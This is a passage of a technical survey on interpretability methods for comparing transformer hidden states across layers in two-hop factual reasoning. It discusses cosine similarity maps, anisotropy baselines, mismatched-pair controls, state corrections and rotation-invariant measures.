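With updates a fifth as long as the state (ρ = 0.2), the cosine falls by 2% per layer and is still at 91% of its original value after five layers. An update of this size can turn the state by at most 11.5 degrees, so if one cell is 0.90, the next cell in its row must lie between 0.79 and 0.97, whatever the layer computes. The same holds down each column, because the atomic fact's states also change by small additions.

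How far a match spreads across layers depends on the model and can be measured by the similarity between layers within a single run. Researchers mapped this similarity before anyone applied the method to two-hop questions. Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, compared the layers of three language models fine-tuned on twelve language-understanding tasks. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA) rather than the cosine of individual states. CKA compares how two layers arrange a whole set of inputs. In two of the models the layers fell into an early and a late cluster, with high similarity inside each cluster and low similarity between them.

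Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, then used the plain cosine, input by input, mostly in a vision transformer. Similarity was higher between layers that were closer together. When they trained the model on a large set of images, the high values formed a narrow band along the diagonal, and the states of distant layers were almost at right angles. When they trained it on a small set, the high values covered a broad block of upper layers. They also proved that similarity to the last layer rises steadily if a state moves in a straight line from its first value to its last, so a smooth rise needs no special mechanism. For example, if a state moves in four equal steps between two states of equal length at right angles, its cosines with the final state are 0, 0.32, 0.71, 0.95 and 1.

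A second possible cause of high similarity between neighbouring layers is anisotropy, the tendency of a transformer's states to point in a narrow range of directions. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports cosines close to 1 between neighbouring layers of large language models and attributes them to anisotropy. Jiang and colleagues subtracted each layer's mean state before taking cosines, which removes a direction common to all inputs, and adjacent layers were still highly similar for most inputs. In their model, at least, the residual stream was enough to produce high similarity.

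A map of one run is symmetric and has a main diagonal of exactly 1, so a ridge of high values beside the diagonal is expected in any residual network. Neither property is guaranteed when the map compares two different inputs. Phang and colleagues made a related comparison between a fine-tuned model and the original on the same inputs, and found that the fine-tuned model's later layers resembled no layer of the original. In a two-hop comparison, the model stays the same and the input changes. A high value away from the main diagonal can then be informative, but only if it is higher than a match elsewhere in the matrix would produce by spreading to nearby cells.

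The single-run maps give an estimate of that spread. If the atomic state after layer i matches the query's state after layer j, spread alone should give roughly

M[i, j′] ≈ M[i, j] × cos(h^j, h^j′)

where both states in the last factor come from the query. In the example, the query's states after layers 3 and 4 have a cosine of 0.86, so the match at (1, 3) predicts 0.98 × 0.86 = 0.85 for (1, 4), which is the value in the table. That cell adds no evidence. Moving one step along the diagonal to (2, 4) requires a factor for each run, 0.86 in both cases, and the prediction is about 0.72. The actual value is 0.99. The excess arises because both runs added the same feature, so a diagonal that stays high over several steps is better evidence than a broad peak around one cell.

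### What each hypothesis predicts

The following table lists the main patterns, using an eight-layer model as the example.

| Pattern | High cells | Explanation in terms of processing | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main diagonal | (0, 0), (1, 1) to (8, 8) | both inputs go through the same processing at the same depth | a shared token |
| Displaced diagonal | (0, 4), (1, 5) to (4, 8) | the query repeats the atomic fact's early processing four layers later | a second store of facts in the same format |
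| Isolated cell | for example (1, 5) alone | the states coincide once, with different processing before and after | an error in numbering or normalisation |
| Uniform block | for example rows 2 to 6, columns 3 to 8 | the states change slowly in both runs | a component common to all inputs |
| Last rows and columns | for example rows 5 to 8, columns 7 and 8 | both runs have reached the same output | the same, if the query's answer is memorised |

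A two-step calculation should not produce a high main diagonal. In the r1–e2 matrix, a high diagonal would mean that "performer" resembles "Lennon" from the start, before the model has identified who performed the song. In the r2–r2 matrix, the shared token raises similarity in the early cells. If the diagonal stays high after the token's influence has faded, the model is processing "spouse" at the same layers whether or not it has to find Lennon first, which suggests a memorised answer or a shortcut.

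An equal-layer comparison is still useful when it covers several atomic facts. Liu, Liu and colleagues compared each multi-hop question with the single-hop question for each of its steps. At the subject token, the multi-hop state was more similar to the earlier hops in shallow layers and gradually became more similar to the later hops in deeper ones. This shows which fact a state resembles at each depth, but not whether the model processes that fact later than it would if asked the single-hop question alone.

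If the model reuses its lower layers, high similarities should lie along a displaced diagonal. Attention in layer 1 reads the states at layer 0, and attention in layer 5 reads those at layer 4. For layer 5 to repeat what layer 1 does with an atomic fact, the query's layer-4 state at r1 has to match the embedding of e2, and its layer-4 state at r2 has to match the embedding of r2. Both matrices should therefore show high similarity at (0, 4), and the diagonals should continue from there with the same displacement. If only one matrix shows a match, layer 5 receives one familiar input and one unfamiliar one.

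The displacement also has to be larger than the spread. ALBERT, one of the models Phang and colleagues studied, uses the same weights in every layer. Repeating a single layer like this should produce a displacement of one place, which is hard to distinguish from the ordinary similarity between neighbouring layers. A repeated block of four layers is easier to test because the displacement should be four places.

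A diagonal displaced to the left, such as (5, 1), (6, 2) and (7, 3), would mean that the query reaches similar hidden states in earlier layers than the atomic fact does. In the r2–r2 matrix, this could happen if the model recalls a memorised two-hop answer in an earlier layer than it looks up the single fact. Swapped axes are a more likely explanation, so they are worth ruling out first.

In the residual stream, a high cell surrounded by low ones should be rare. It is geometrically impossible when updates are small, but it can occur where a layer makes a very large update, for example by adding or cancelling a massive activation, so the lengths of the states are the first thing to check. In a matrix of block outputs, a single repeated step would appear as an isolated high cell, because outputs do not carry over from one layer to the next.

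A uniform block does not identify any particular layer. Phang and colleagues suspected that the similar upper layers in their models were doing little. When they removed the top four layers from a model trained to classify Yelp reviews, its score fell only from 96.1 to 95.5. Slow change was therefore a good explanation in that case, though the map alone had not established it. The alternative explanation is a component common to the hidden states. Mismatched pairs help to check for one, because it would raise their cosines as well.

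A shared answer should produce high values in the last rows and columns of the r2–r2 matrix. This region need not be square. If the answer appears by layer 5 for the atomic fact but only at layer 7 for the query, the region covers four rows and two columns. A displaced diagonal that runs into this region can look longer than it is, so the cells in the upper rows, before the answer appears for the atomic fact, matter most.

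### Comparing updates instead of states

Spread comes from content that a state inherits from earlier layers. Subtracting consecutive states removes it and leaves only what each layer added:

U[i, j] = cos(A[i] − A[i−1], B[j] − B[j−1]), for i and j from 1 to L

In the four-layer example, U is 1 at (1, 3) and (2, 4) and 0 in the other 14 cells, because one run adds f1 and f2 two layers later than the other and nothing else matches. The subtraction also removes any component that is already in the earlier state and doesn't change, which reduces the influence of common components.

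But U has no counterpart to the match at (0, 2), where the query's state resembles the embedding of "Lennon". The atomic fact includes "Lennon" as an input token, while the query builds up a representation of Lennon over two layers, so no single update corresponds to the match. State similarity is the right measure of whether the bridge entity is represented in the same format as in the atomic fact. Update similarity tests whether the layers then change the state in the same way. This is closer to a test of shared computation, though two layers with different weights can still add the same vector. At r2, the shared answer could also explain similar updates, since both runs must add e3 at some point.

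In trained models, updates from different layers are much less alike than states are. In *Loop-μP*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found low similarity overall among the updates of a 48-layer language model, with some agreement between nearby layers. The updates added by repeated passes in looped models were mostly more similar to one another. A high cell in U is therefore less likely to be a by-product of its neighbours than a high cell in M is, although nearby cells are not fully independent.

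We can also compare an update with the stream it joins, within one run. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) interprets a cosine near zero as a new feature, a negative one as erasure and a positive one as amplification. These interpretations fit best when the cosine is taken with the state before the addition. In the example, layer 2 of the query adds n − 3p, which has a cosine of −0.57 with the state before it because it mostly erases "performer". Layer 3 adds 3f1, a new feature, and has a cosine of 0. However, the paper takes the cosine with the state after the addition, which already contains the update. This changes the values to 0.08 and 0.59, so the erasure looks like a new feature and the new feature looks like amplification. The two cosines are close only when the updates are short relative to the state.

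Update similarity ignores length, so a tiny update that hardly affects the stream counts as much as a large one. The lengths should be reported alongside U. Two runs may also divide the same step differently between layers. If one run adds f1 and f2 in successive layers and the other adds both at once, f1 and f2 each have a cosine of only 0.71 with the combined update, although the totals are identical. Comparing the total change over several layers avoids this. For an eight-layer model that loops a block of four, this means comparing h^4 − h^0 in the atomic fact with h^8 − h^4 in the query. However, this comparison doesn't show which layer within the block produced the match.

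## Setting a baseline for high similarity

A cosine of 0.8 between two hidden states means little without knowing the cosine between hidden states from unrelated inputs. In trained language models, that cosine is often above 0.6 and sometimes reaches 0.99. Hidden states aren't random directions, which would give a much lower baseline. In d dimensions, the cosine between random directions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. Zhang and colleagues use states with 768 dimensions, which gives a standard deviation of 0.036, so 0.8 would lie 22 standard deviations above the average for random directions.

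### Two ways to get a high cosine without a match

Suppose every hidden state is the sum of a common component of length 2, which is the same for all inputs, and a specific component of length 1 at right angles to it. For two unrelated inputs whose specific components are also at right angles to each other, the dot product is 2 × 2 = 4 and each squared length is 4 + 1 = 5. The cosine is therefore 4/5 = 0.8, even though the specific components have no similarity. Subtracting the common component from both states reduces the cosine to 0.

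The common component also leaves less room for a real match to show. If the specific parts have a cosine of ρ, the whole states have a cosine of (4 + ρ)/5. A half match (ρ = 0.5) scores 0.9 and a perfect one scores 1, so everything of interest happens between 0.8 and 1. For a baseline b, which here is 0.8, the general form is

cos = b + (1 − b)ρ

A single large coordinate can also raise the cosine. Suppose one of the 768 coordinates is 30 in both states and the other 767 vary independently around 0 with a variance of 1. The large coordinate adds 900 to the dot product, and the others add about 0 because their products cancel. Each state's squared length is about 900 + 767 = 1,667, so the cosine is about 900/1,667, or 0.54.

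### How similar unrelated states are in trained models

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the average cosine between randomly chosen words in the early language models ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. This average is the standard measure of anisotropy. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose to almost 1 in layer 12. A high average can reverse the meaning of a result. If two occurrences of the same word have a cosine of 0.95 but random words average 0.99, the word's states are less alike than those of unrelated words.

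In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) traced much of this similarity to a few dimensions. They wrote the cosine as a sum with one term per dimension, u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), and averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In the last layer of GPT-2, where the average cosine was 0.885, one of the 768 dimensions contributed 76% of it and three contributed 97%. In layer 11 of XLNet, which also has 768 dimensions, a single dimension contributed over 99%. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed vector, had average cosines of 0.13 and 0.10, and no dimension dominated.

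A dominant dimension can also determine which pairs look similar. If the large coordinate in the example above is +30 for half of the inputs and −30 for the rest, unrelated pairs score 0.54 or −0.54, depending on whether the signs agree. These scores average 0, so the problem doesn't show up in the average. Timkey and van Schijndel tested for this by deleting the top dimensions and correlating the new cosines with the original ones. In GPT-2's last layer, the new cosines explained only 23% of the variance in the originals after three dimensions were deleted. In layer 11 of BERT, they explained only 5% after one dimension was deleted. The early layers did not have this problem.

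One of their findings matters for the r1–e2 comparison because e2 is the first token of the atomic fact. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first tokens had an average cosine above 0.99, while tokens in other positions averaged 0.62. In such a model, "Lennon" and "Bowie" would have almost the same hidden state in first position, so their similarity to the query would be about the same.

The cause is probably the massive activations described earlier. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found them in many models, always in a few fixed dimensions. They occur only at the first token in GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, but also at the first full stop or line break in LLaMA2-7B. Over 100 text sequences, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, while a typical activation was about 0.2.

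They then set four of these values to zero in LLaMA2-7B, at the layer where the values first appear, and the model's average accuracy on five question sets fell from 69% to 37%. Setting the values to their averages instead left accuracy at 69%. The model depends on these values, but they are nearly the same for every input, so they can't be used to tell which entity a state represents.

Timkey and van Schijndel seem to have found the opposite, since zeroing the dimensions that dominate the cosine hardly changed the predictions of GPT-2 or XLNet in the final layer. But they examined only the last four layers, which have few or no layers after them to use the values. Sun, Chen and colleagues altered the hidden states near the bottom of the network, where every later layer depends on them. A dimension can matter for attention in the middle layers but have little effect on the final prediction.

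### What recent work has confirmed and disputed

Hidden states in newer models are no closer to pointing in random directions than those in older models. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) measured the cosine similarity of 5,000 random pairs of hidden states per layer in 21 models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. At the layers where each model's languages overlapped most, the average ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports averages above 0.90 for unrelated questions in several Qwen models.

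The baseline also depends on which vector the researcher saves. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compares ten sentences on unrelated topics in Mamba, a language model that carries a running state instead of using attention. The average cosine similarity between sentences was 0.9999 for the final running states and 0.45 for the averaged token outputs.

Large coordinates are less universal. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximum values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. A high baseline also doesn't always come from a few dimensions, although Timkey and van Schijndel concluded that it did in the four transformers they studied. Holmström and colleagues counted the principal components, the directions along which states vary most, needed to cover 98% of the variance. Qwen3-8B needed two and OPT-6.7B needed 3,477, yet random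 states in both models had an average cosine of 0.99. Principal components normally describe variation around the mean, so OPT's high cosine probably comes from an offset common to all states. Subtracting the mean should remove most of OPT's high similarity, but two directions would still dominate in Qwen3-8B.

Researchers disagree about why hidden states tend to point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy. One early explanation was that training on text with many rare words pushes the states together. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2023), in *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?*, found anisotropy in language models whose training objectives should avoid that effect, and in transformers trained on other kinds of data. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) links it to the attention mechanism, partly by analysing untrained layers, but its evidence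 is correlational.

Anisotropy need not harm the model. In the comparison by Holmström and colleagues, the two model families that transferred best between languages were also the most anisotropic. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) suggests that anisotropy may reflect a useful reduction in the number of dimensions. A measure of reuse has to account for the high baseline whatever its cause.

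### Cosines that depend on scaling

Training can also leave the scale of individual coordinates undetermined. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) showed this for a simple recommendation model, which predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of two learned vectors. For example, two items with vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate of every item by 3 and dividing the first coordinate of every user by 3 leaves all predictions unchanged, but the two items become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine rises to 8/10 = 0.8.

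The scale may be arbitrary, depending on how training penalises large values. Steck and colleagues proved that any rescaling gives an equally good solution under one common penalty. The solution under another penalty is unique up to rotation, which does not affect cosines. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, but tested only linear models on simulated data.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replied that the problem disappears if training keeps every item vector at length 1. Normalising after training is too late, because the arbitrary scale has already affected the angles. The proof has a gap, though. Multiplying the first squared coordinate by 1.5 and the second by 0.5 keeps the vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) at length 1 but raises their cosine from 0 to 0.5. Such a rescaling is rarely possible with many varied vectors, so the advice is still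 sound. Bouhsine concedes that deep networks are a problem, since each layer can acquire its own scaling.

The exact freedom to rescale coordinates does not extend to a transformer's residual stream, because layer normalisation divides each state by its own standard deviation, and rescaling a single coordinate would change that divisor differently for different states. The freedom does exist inside attention in models with learned position vectors. Each attention score is a dot product between a query and a key, so multiplying one coordinate of every query by 3 and dividing the matching coordinate of every key by 3 leaves the scores unchanged. This makes cosines between the vectors inside attention harder to interpret than cosines between residual states. Even in the residual stream, training sets the scale of each coordinate to reduce the loss, and that scale may not suit a measure of similarity.

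### Mismatched pairs

The most direct baseline pairs the two-hop query with the wrong atomic fact. The states then come from the same model, layers and positions, so a common component or a large coordinate raises the mismatched score too. Different wrong facts test different explanations. The table uses the query (*Imagine*, performer, spouse), whose matched fact is (Lennon, spouse) → Ono.

| Pair | Example of the atomic fact | Explanation tested at r2–r2 | Use at r1–e2 |
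|---|---|---|---|
| Same r2, another e2 | (Bowie, spouse) → Iman | shared relation token, position and common component | main baseline |
| Same e2, another r2 | (Lennon, birthplace) → Liverpool | the entity alone, whatever the relation | none, identical to the matched pair |
| Same answer by another route | (Sean Lennon, mother) → Ono | the shared answer | another unrelated entity |
| Fully shuffled | (Bowie, birthplace) → London | position and common component | same as for another e2 |
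| Matched pair, untrained model | (Lennon, spouse) | the architecture and the input tokens | the same |

For the r1–e2 comparison, the relevant test replaces Lennon with Bowie. If the matched score is higher than the Bowie score, the excess comes from the entity. Changing the relation instead has no effect because of the causal mask, so any difference between the matrices with and without that change points to a bug.

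The r2–r2 comparison is harder because changing the bridge entity usually changes the answer too. Replacing Lennon with Bowie, for example, changes the answer from Ono to Iman. If the matched pair scores above this baseline, the difference could therefore come from sharing the bridge entity or from sharing the answer. The pair with the same answer avoids this problem, but it no longer shares the relation or the entity.

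Suppose that at one cell the matched pair scores 0.9, the pair with the same relation 0.6, the pair with the same answer 0.7 and the shuffled pair 0.4. The matched score exceeds every baseline by at least 0.2. But compared with the shuffled pair, sharing the relation adds 0.2 and sharing the answer adds 0.3. If these effects are additive, a pair that shares both would score 0.9 even without sharing the bridge entity. The effects may not be additive, so it is better to measure this baseline directly, using an atomic fact with the same relation and answer but a different entity.

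Relations with few possible answers supply many such facts. John Lennon and David Bowie were both born in the United Kingdom, so (Bowie, country of birth) is a good control for a query about the birth country of the performer of *Imagine*. In the random world of Zhang and colleagues, where each of 2,000 entities has 20 facts with randomly chosen answers, an answer appears in about 20 other facts on average. The facts are spread across 200 relations, so only about one query in ten has a control that also shares its relation. A test set of 3,000 queries would still give around 300 controls.

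The pair with the same entity but a different relation tests whether the state at r2 encodes more than the entity. If (Lennon, birthplace) scores as high as (Lennon, spouse) at some cell, the similarity there may only mean that information about Lennon has reached r2 in both runs. That would support a shared format for the entity, but not a shared lookup of his spouse.

The fully shuffled pair gives the lowest useful baseline, but it is too lenient to use alone. In almost any model that answers correctly, the matched pair will have higher similarity at r2 whenever the relation token remains or the answers agree.

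An untrained model with the same architecture tests how much of the similarity pattern comes from the architecture alone. Even with random weights, the residual stream carries the token r2 up through the layers, and a looped model applies the same block twice. If the untrained looped model already shows a displaced diagonal, training can't explain that part of the pattern. Mismatched pairs are still needed, because the untrained model lacks any common component and large coordinates that develop during training.

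The wrong fact should otherwise resemble the right one. The model should answer questions about both correctly. If the right fact is in-distribution, the wrong one should be too, because the model used in-distribution and out-of-distribution facts differently in training. In English prompts, the wrong entity should be of the same type and have a similar number of tokens, so Bowie is a better choice than Paris.

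### Subtracting the baseline in every cell

The result to report is the difference

Δ[i, j] = average M[i, j] over matched pairs − average M[i, j] over mismatched pairs

for every cell of the matrix. Ethayarajh already used a separate baseline for each layer, the average cosine of random words in that layer. A layer-by-layer matrix needs more than that, because cell (1, 5) compares layer 1 of one run with layer 5 of another. The common component may point in one direction after layer 1 and in a different one after layer 5, and then the baseline for the cell is low even if it is high within each layer.

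Baselines can also jump between neighbouring layers. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that the cosine similarity between random words rises suddenly at the second layer of all the Llama models it covers, then falls. Zhang and colleagues averaged only matched pairs, and in a plot of those pairs alone, such a jump would look like a feature of two-hop reasoning.

The fully shuffled baseline is the average cosine over all possible pairings, and it can be computed exactly without sampling. Let a be the mean of the atomic states at layer i after each is scaled to length 1, and let b be the same mean for the query states at layer j. The baseline is then the dot product a · b. With 3,000 queries and 3,000 facts, this covers nine million pairs for each cell, of which only one in 3,000 is a matched pair. The more specific baselines require listing the pairs.

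The difference between matched and mismatched pairs is easier to interpret when the mismatched baseline is shown with it. Suppose matched pairs score 0.95 and mismatched pairs 0.90 in one cell, while the scores in another cell are 0.60 and 0.20. The differences are 0.05 and 0.40, so a map of differences alone would make the second cell look eight times stronger. But the formula cos = b + (1 − b)ρ, where b is the baseline and ρ is the similarity of the specific parts, gives ρ = 0.5 in both cells, so the specific parts match equally well.

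Dividing the difference by 1 − b corrects for this, and *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* uses that normalisation. The normalised result becomes unstable when the baseline is close to 1. At b = 0.99, an error of 0.005 in the difference becomes an error of 0.5 in the result. The normalisation also assumes that the common component makes up the same share of both states. If that component dominates the state at e2 but hardly affects the state at r1, even a perfect match of the specific parts scores below 1. Publishing the matched matrix, the mismatched matrix and their difference lets readers check all of this.

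### Correcting the states before comparing them

Subtracting a baseline changes the score but leaves the states alone. The alternative is to remove the common component or the large coordinates before taking the cosine. There are four usual methods:

- Centring subtracts the average state, separately for each layer and position.
- Standardising also divides each dimension by its standard deviation across inputs.
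- Removing top components subtracts the average state and then deletes the few directions with the most variance.
- Rank correlation replaces each entry by its rank among the entries of the same state, then correlates the ranks.

The next table shows them applied to the invented examples from this section. The two inputs are unrelated in every example, so the right answer is 0. The common component in the first column is spread evenly over all dimensions.

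| Method | Common component of length 2 | One coordinate at 30 | One coordinate at +30 or −30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.54 | ±0.54 |
| Centring | 0 | 0 | ±0.54 |
| Standardising | 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| Removing top components | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | 0.79 | about 0 | about 0 |

Centring fails when a coordinate varies widely around an average of 0, because subtracting the average changes nothing. Rank correlation limits the effect of any single large coordinate, since a value of 30, for example, becomes the highest of 768 ranks, but it removes almost none of the effect of a component that moderately affects all dimensions.

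Real models behave in much the same way. Timkey and van Schijndel compared the methods by how well the corrected cosines agreed with human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. Standardising worked best and improved agreement in every layer except the early ones of BERT. Centring helped in most models but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions also vary widely. Removing seven components failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Removing only one gave better results in RoBERTa, but no number helped much in GPT-2. Rank correlation improved agreement in every layer, though often by less than standardising. However, agreement with human ratings is only loosely related to whether a model reuses representations, and random symbolic entities have no human ratings.

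Every correction can also remove part of a real match. Centring removes whatever the sampled inputs have in common. For example, if all the queries end in "spouse", the average state at r2 contains the model's representation of "spouse", and subtracting it removes any similarity in how the two runs process that relation. Small samples also distort the cosine. With N equally distinct entities, centring gives mismatched pairs a cosine of −1/(N − 1), which is −0.11 for ten entities and −1 for two. Calculating the averages on a large, separate set of inputs with many relations avoids both problems. Centring each position separately also hides constant differences between positions.

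Standardising gives every dimension equal weight, including those that the model hardly uses. Suppose Lennon's identity occupies ten dimensions with a standard deviation of 5, and the other 758 contain unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 1. A matched pair that agrees perfectly on the ten dimensions has a cosine of 250/1,008, or 0.25. After standardising, the cosine is 10/768, or 0.01, which is too small to distinguish from noise. If the researcher standardises the atomic states and the query states separately, a dimension that is ten times larger in one run than in the other ends up the same size in both, which erases a difference in format.

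Removing the top components makes sense only if the directions with the most variance are uninformative. Holmström and colleagues found a case where this is roughly true. In the middle layers of several models, two components covered 98% of the variance, yet a classifier restricted to them identified the language of the text no better than chance. With the remaining directions, it was right 96% to 99% of the time. But this tested only for language, and the top components may hold other information. In a small model trained only on symbolic facts, the largest differences between states at r2 may well be the differences between relations, so deleting seven components could delete part of the second hop.

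Rank correlation discards the size of each entry, so if a few large entries encode the entity, they count for little more than the entries ranked next to them.

The natural first result to report is the difference in cosine similarity between matched and mismatched pairs on the uncorrected states, since those are the states the layers process. Repeating the comparison with the corrections shows how much of that difference depends on a few dimensions or on a constant offset. The mismatched pairs are still needed after correction, because none of the four methods removes similarity that comes from a relation or answer shared within a specific pair.

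If the corrections disagree, the decomposition by Timkey and van Schijndel can show why. The cosine and Δ are both sums over dimensions, so a researcher can list how much each dimension contributes to the excess of the matched pairs at a given cell. An excess spread over hundreds of dimensions will usually remain after standardising. If three dimensions contribute most of it, standardising will nearly remove it, and whether those three matter depends on how the model uses them.

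## Comparing layers that encode information differently

A baseline guards against misleadingly high cosines, but a low cosine can also mislead. If a later layer represents Lennon in a rotated or rescaled form, its cosine with an earlier layer can be close to 0 even though both layers contain the same information.

### A rotation that makes every cosine zero

The quarter turn that took (3, 4) to (−4, 3) gives a cosine of 0 for every input, because it replaces (a, b) with (−b, a) and their dot product is −ab + ab = 0. Yet one fixed matrix R performs the turn, and its transpose Rᵀ reverses it. In 768 dimensions, a randomly chosen rotation typically gives a cosine near 0. Matched pairs then score no higher than mismatched ones, so subtracting a baseline doesn't reveal the match.

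An ordinary transformer can easily compensate for such a rotation. If one layer reads a state x through the weights W, a later layer with the weights WRᵀ gets the same result from the rotated state Rx, because WRᵀRx = Wx. The original weights would produce WRx, which generally differs from Wx.

The low cosine is therefore misleading as a measure of shared information but mostly accurate as a measure of shared format, meaning whether the same weights could read both states. Cosine can still understate shared format if the states contain a lot of unrelated material. Suppose two states encode Lennon with the same vector of length 3, and each also contains its own unrelated vector of length 9, with all three vectors at right angles to one another. The cosine of the two states is 9/90, or 0.1, although weights that respond only to the Lennon direction get the same value from both. A mismatched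 baseline does help in this case, because unrelated pairs would average 0.

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, show how much format can matter. They trained a looped transformer that applies its block of layers twice. The training data covered two separate graphs of 500 entities but included two-hop questions from only one. After the first pass, the state at r1 gave the correct bridge entity a probability of 1.000 on both in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) questions. But its average cosine with that entity's embedding was only 0.327 on ID questions and 0.266 on OOD questions. Final accuracy was 71.1% on ID questions and 8.3% on OOD questions.

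A hidden state can have a low cosine with the right entity's embedding and still decode to that entity with near certainty, because decoding depends on how far the right entity's score exceeds the others. Suppose all embeddings have length 1 and the state has length 50. A cosine of 0.3 with the right embedding then gives a score of 15. If the other 1,049 tokens in the vocabulary score 0, the right one gets a probability of 0.9997.

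Without further training, Fu and colleagues replaced the state at r1 between the two passes with a weighted average of itself and the normalised embedding of its highest-scoring token. An embedding weight of 0.1 raised OOD accuracy to 25.9%, and a weight of about 0.5 brought both accuracies close to 100%. The state had already identified the entity, so the improvement came from changing its form. The cosines (0.327 and 0.266) were much closer than the original accuracies (71.1% and 8.3%), so cosine was a poor guide to the size of the problem. Only ID entities served as bridges in training, so the second pass may have learned to use their unfamiliar form.

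*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that a simplified transformer can learn two-hop reasoning only if its training includes identity examples, which map an entity to itself. With these examples, two-hop reasoning works because the model represents the entity similarly as the output of the first hop and as the input to the second.

### Weak similarity between layers in GPT-J and Llama 3

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu and colleagues found low similarity between layers in two large language models, GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B. They used MQuAKE questions with two to four hops. They counted a case as correct if the model correctly answered the multi-hop question and all its single-hop questions, and as incorrect if it failed only on the multi-hop question. GPT-J had 408 correct and 842 incorrect cases, and Llama 3 had 1,214 correct and 1,294 incorrect.

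One study compared each multi-hop question with its single-hop questions, using attention outputs and feed-forward inputs and outputs at the last subject token and the last token of the prompt. It kept only the same-layer comparisons because similarity between different layers was much weaker, as it shows for GPT-J's feed-forward inputs at the subject token. It attributes the weaker similarity to "mismatched representation spaces".

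They didn't test that explanation, and others are possible. Block outputs do not carry over from one layer to the next, so they should differ between layers even if the format stays the same. The layers may also hold different content at that token. The paper reports similarity scores without giving a formula, and the two studies it cites as precedents use different measures. Phang and colleagues used CKA, while Jiang and colleagues mainly used cosine. CKA ignores rotations, so a rotated format could explain a low cosine but not a low CKA.

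Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so comparing only the same layers uses 32 of the 1,024 possible layer pairs. Low similarity to a later hop at the same layer could mean that the model never retrieved the fact, or that it retrieved it at a different layer. Liu and colleagues dispute the view that models resolve the hops one after another in successive layers. That view predicts matches between different layers, so the same-layer results can't count against it.

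Liu and colleagues also found a similarity gap between correct and incorrect cases that grew for later hops. They conclude that models fail to recall enough of the later facts when these are part of a longer question. At the last token, though, the model's answers offer a simpler explanation. The model gives the same answer to the multi-hop question and its final single-hop question in correct cases but different answers in incorrect ones, so its final states should differ more in incorrect cases, whatever went wrong earlier.

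Their main evidence about order comes from decoding with Patchscopes. They recorded the first layer where they could decode the final answer and the first where they could decode the first bridge entity. They counted a case as a strict inversion if the answer was decodable at an earlier layer than the bridge entity. The table gives their results for cases that Llama 3 8B answered correctly and where both entities were decodable.

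| Hops | Valid cases | Strict inversion | 95% interval | Answer no later than bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37.2% | 31.5–43.3% | 42.6% |
| 3 | 185 | 46.0% | 38.9–53.1% | 58.9% |
| 4 | 116 | 69.8% | 61.0–77.4% | 80.2% |

The increase with the number of hops is clear, but the difference between the average layers is less striking. On four-hop questions, the first bridge entity appeared at the subject token at layer 5.6 on average, and the answer appeared at the last token at layer 4.2. Strict filtering of the decoded text reduced this 1.4-layer difference to 0.8 or 0.2 layers, depending on the filter. In GPT-J, the answer appeared later than the first bridge entity on average for every number of hops. Patchscopes also passes the decoded state through further layers, which may complete a step that the original layers had not.

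To test whether early information affects the answer, Liu and colleagues replaced single activations with ones from a run with noise added to the subject. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer activations at the last few tokens reduced the probability of the answer more than replacing those at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the effect was much weaker at the last tokens than at the subject. So the causal evidence is strongest in GPT-J, but the evidence of inversion comes mainly from Llama 3.

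### Fitting a linear map

A researcher can test whether a change of format explains low similarity by fitting a map from one layer's format to the other's. Let each row of X be the state of an atomic fact at layer i, and the same row of Y the state of its matched query at layer j. After centring both, the linear fit finds the matrix W that minimises ‖XW − Y‖², the sum of squared errors. Its score is

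R² = 1 − ‖XW − Y‖² / ‖Y‖²

This measure is unaffected by any invertible linear change to X, including rotation and unequal stretching. It is also asymmetric. If X contains everything in Y and more, X can predict Y perfectly, but not the reverse.

Such a flexible map can create a match where none exists. Suppose two entities have states (1, 0) and (0, 1). For any target vectors y1 and y2, the matrix with those vectors as its rows maps the first state exactly to y1 and the second exactly to y2. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved more generally that a measure that ignores every invertible linear change can't distinguish between representations whose width is at least the number of examples, provided the examples are linearly independent.

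Using more examples reduces overfitting but doesn't remove it. For unrelated random states of width d, a linear fit on n training examples has an R² of about d/n. With 768 dimensions and 2,000 entities, that is 0.38, and the average cosine between fitted and actual states is about 0.62. The score therefore has to be computed on examples held out from the fit.

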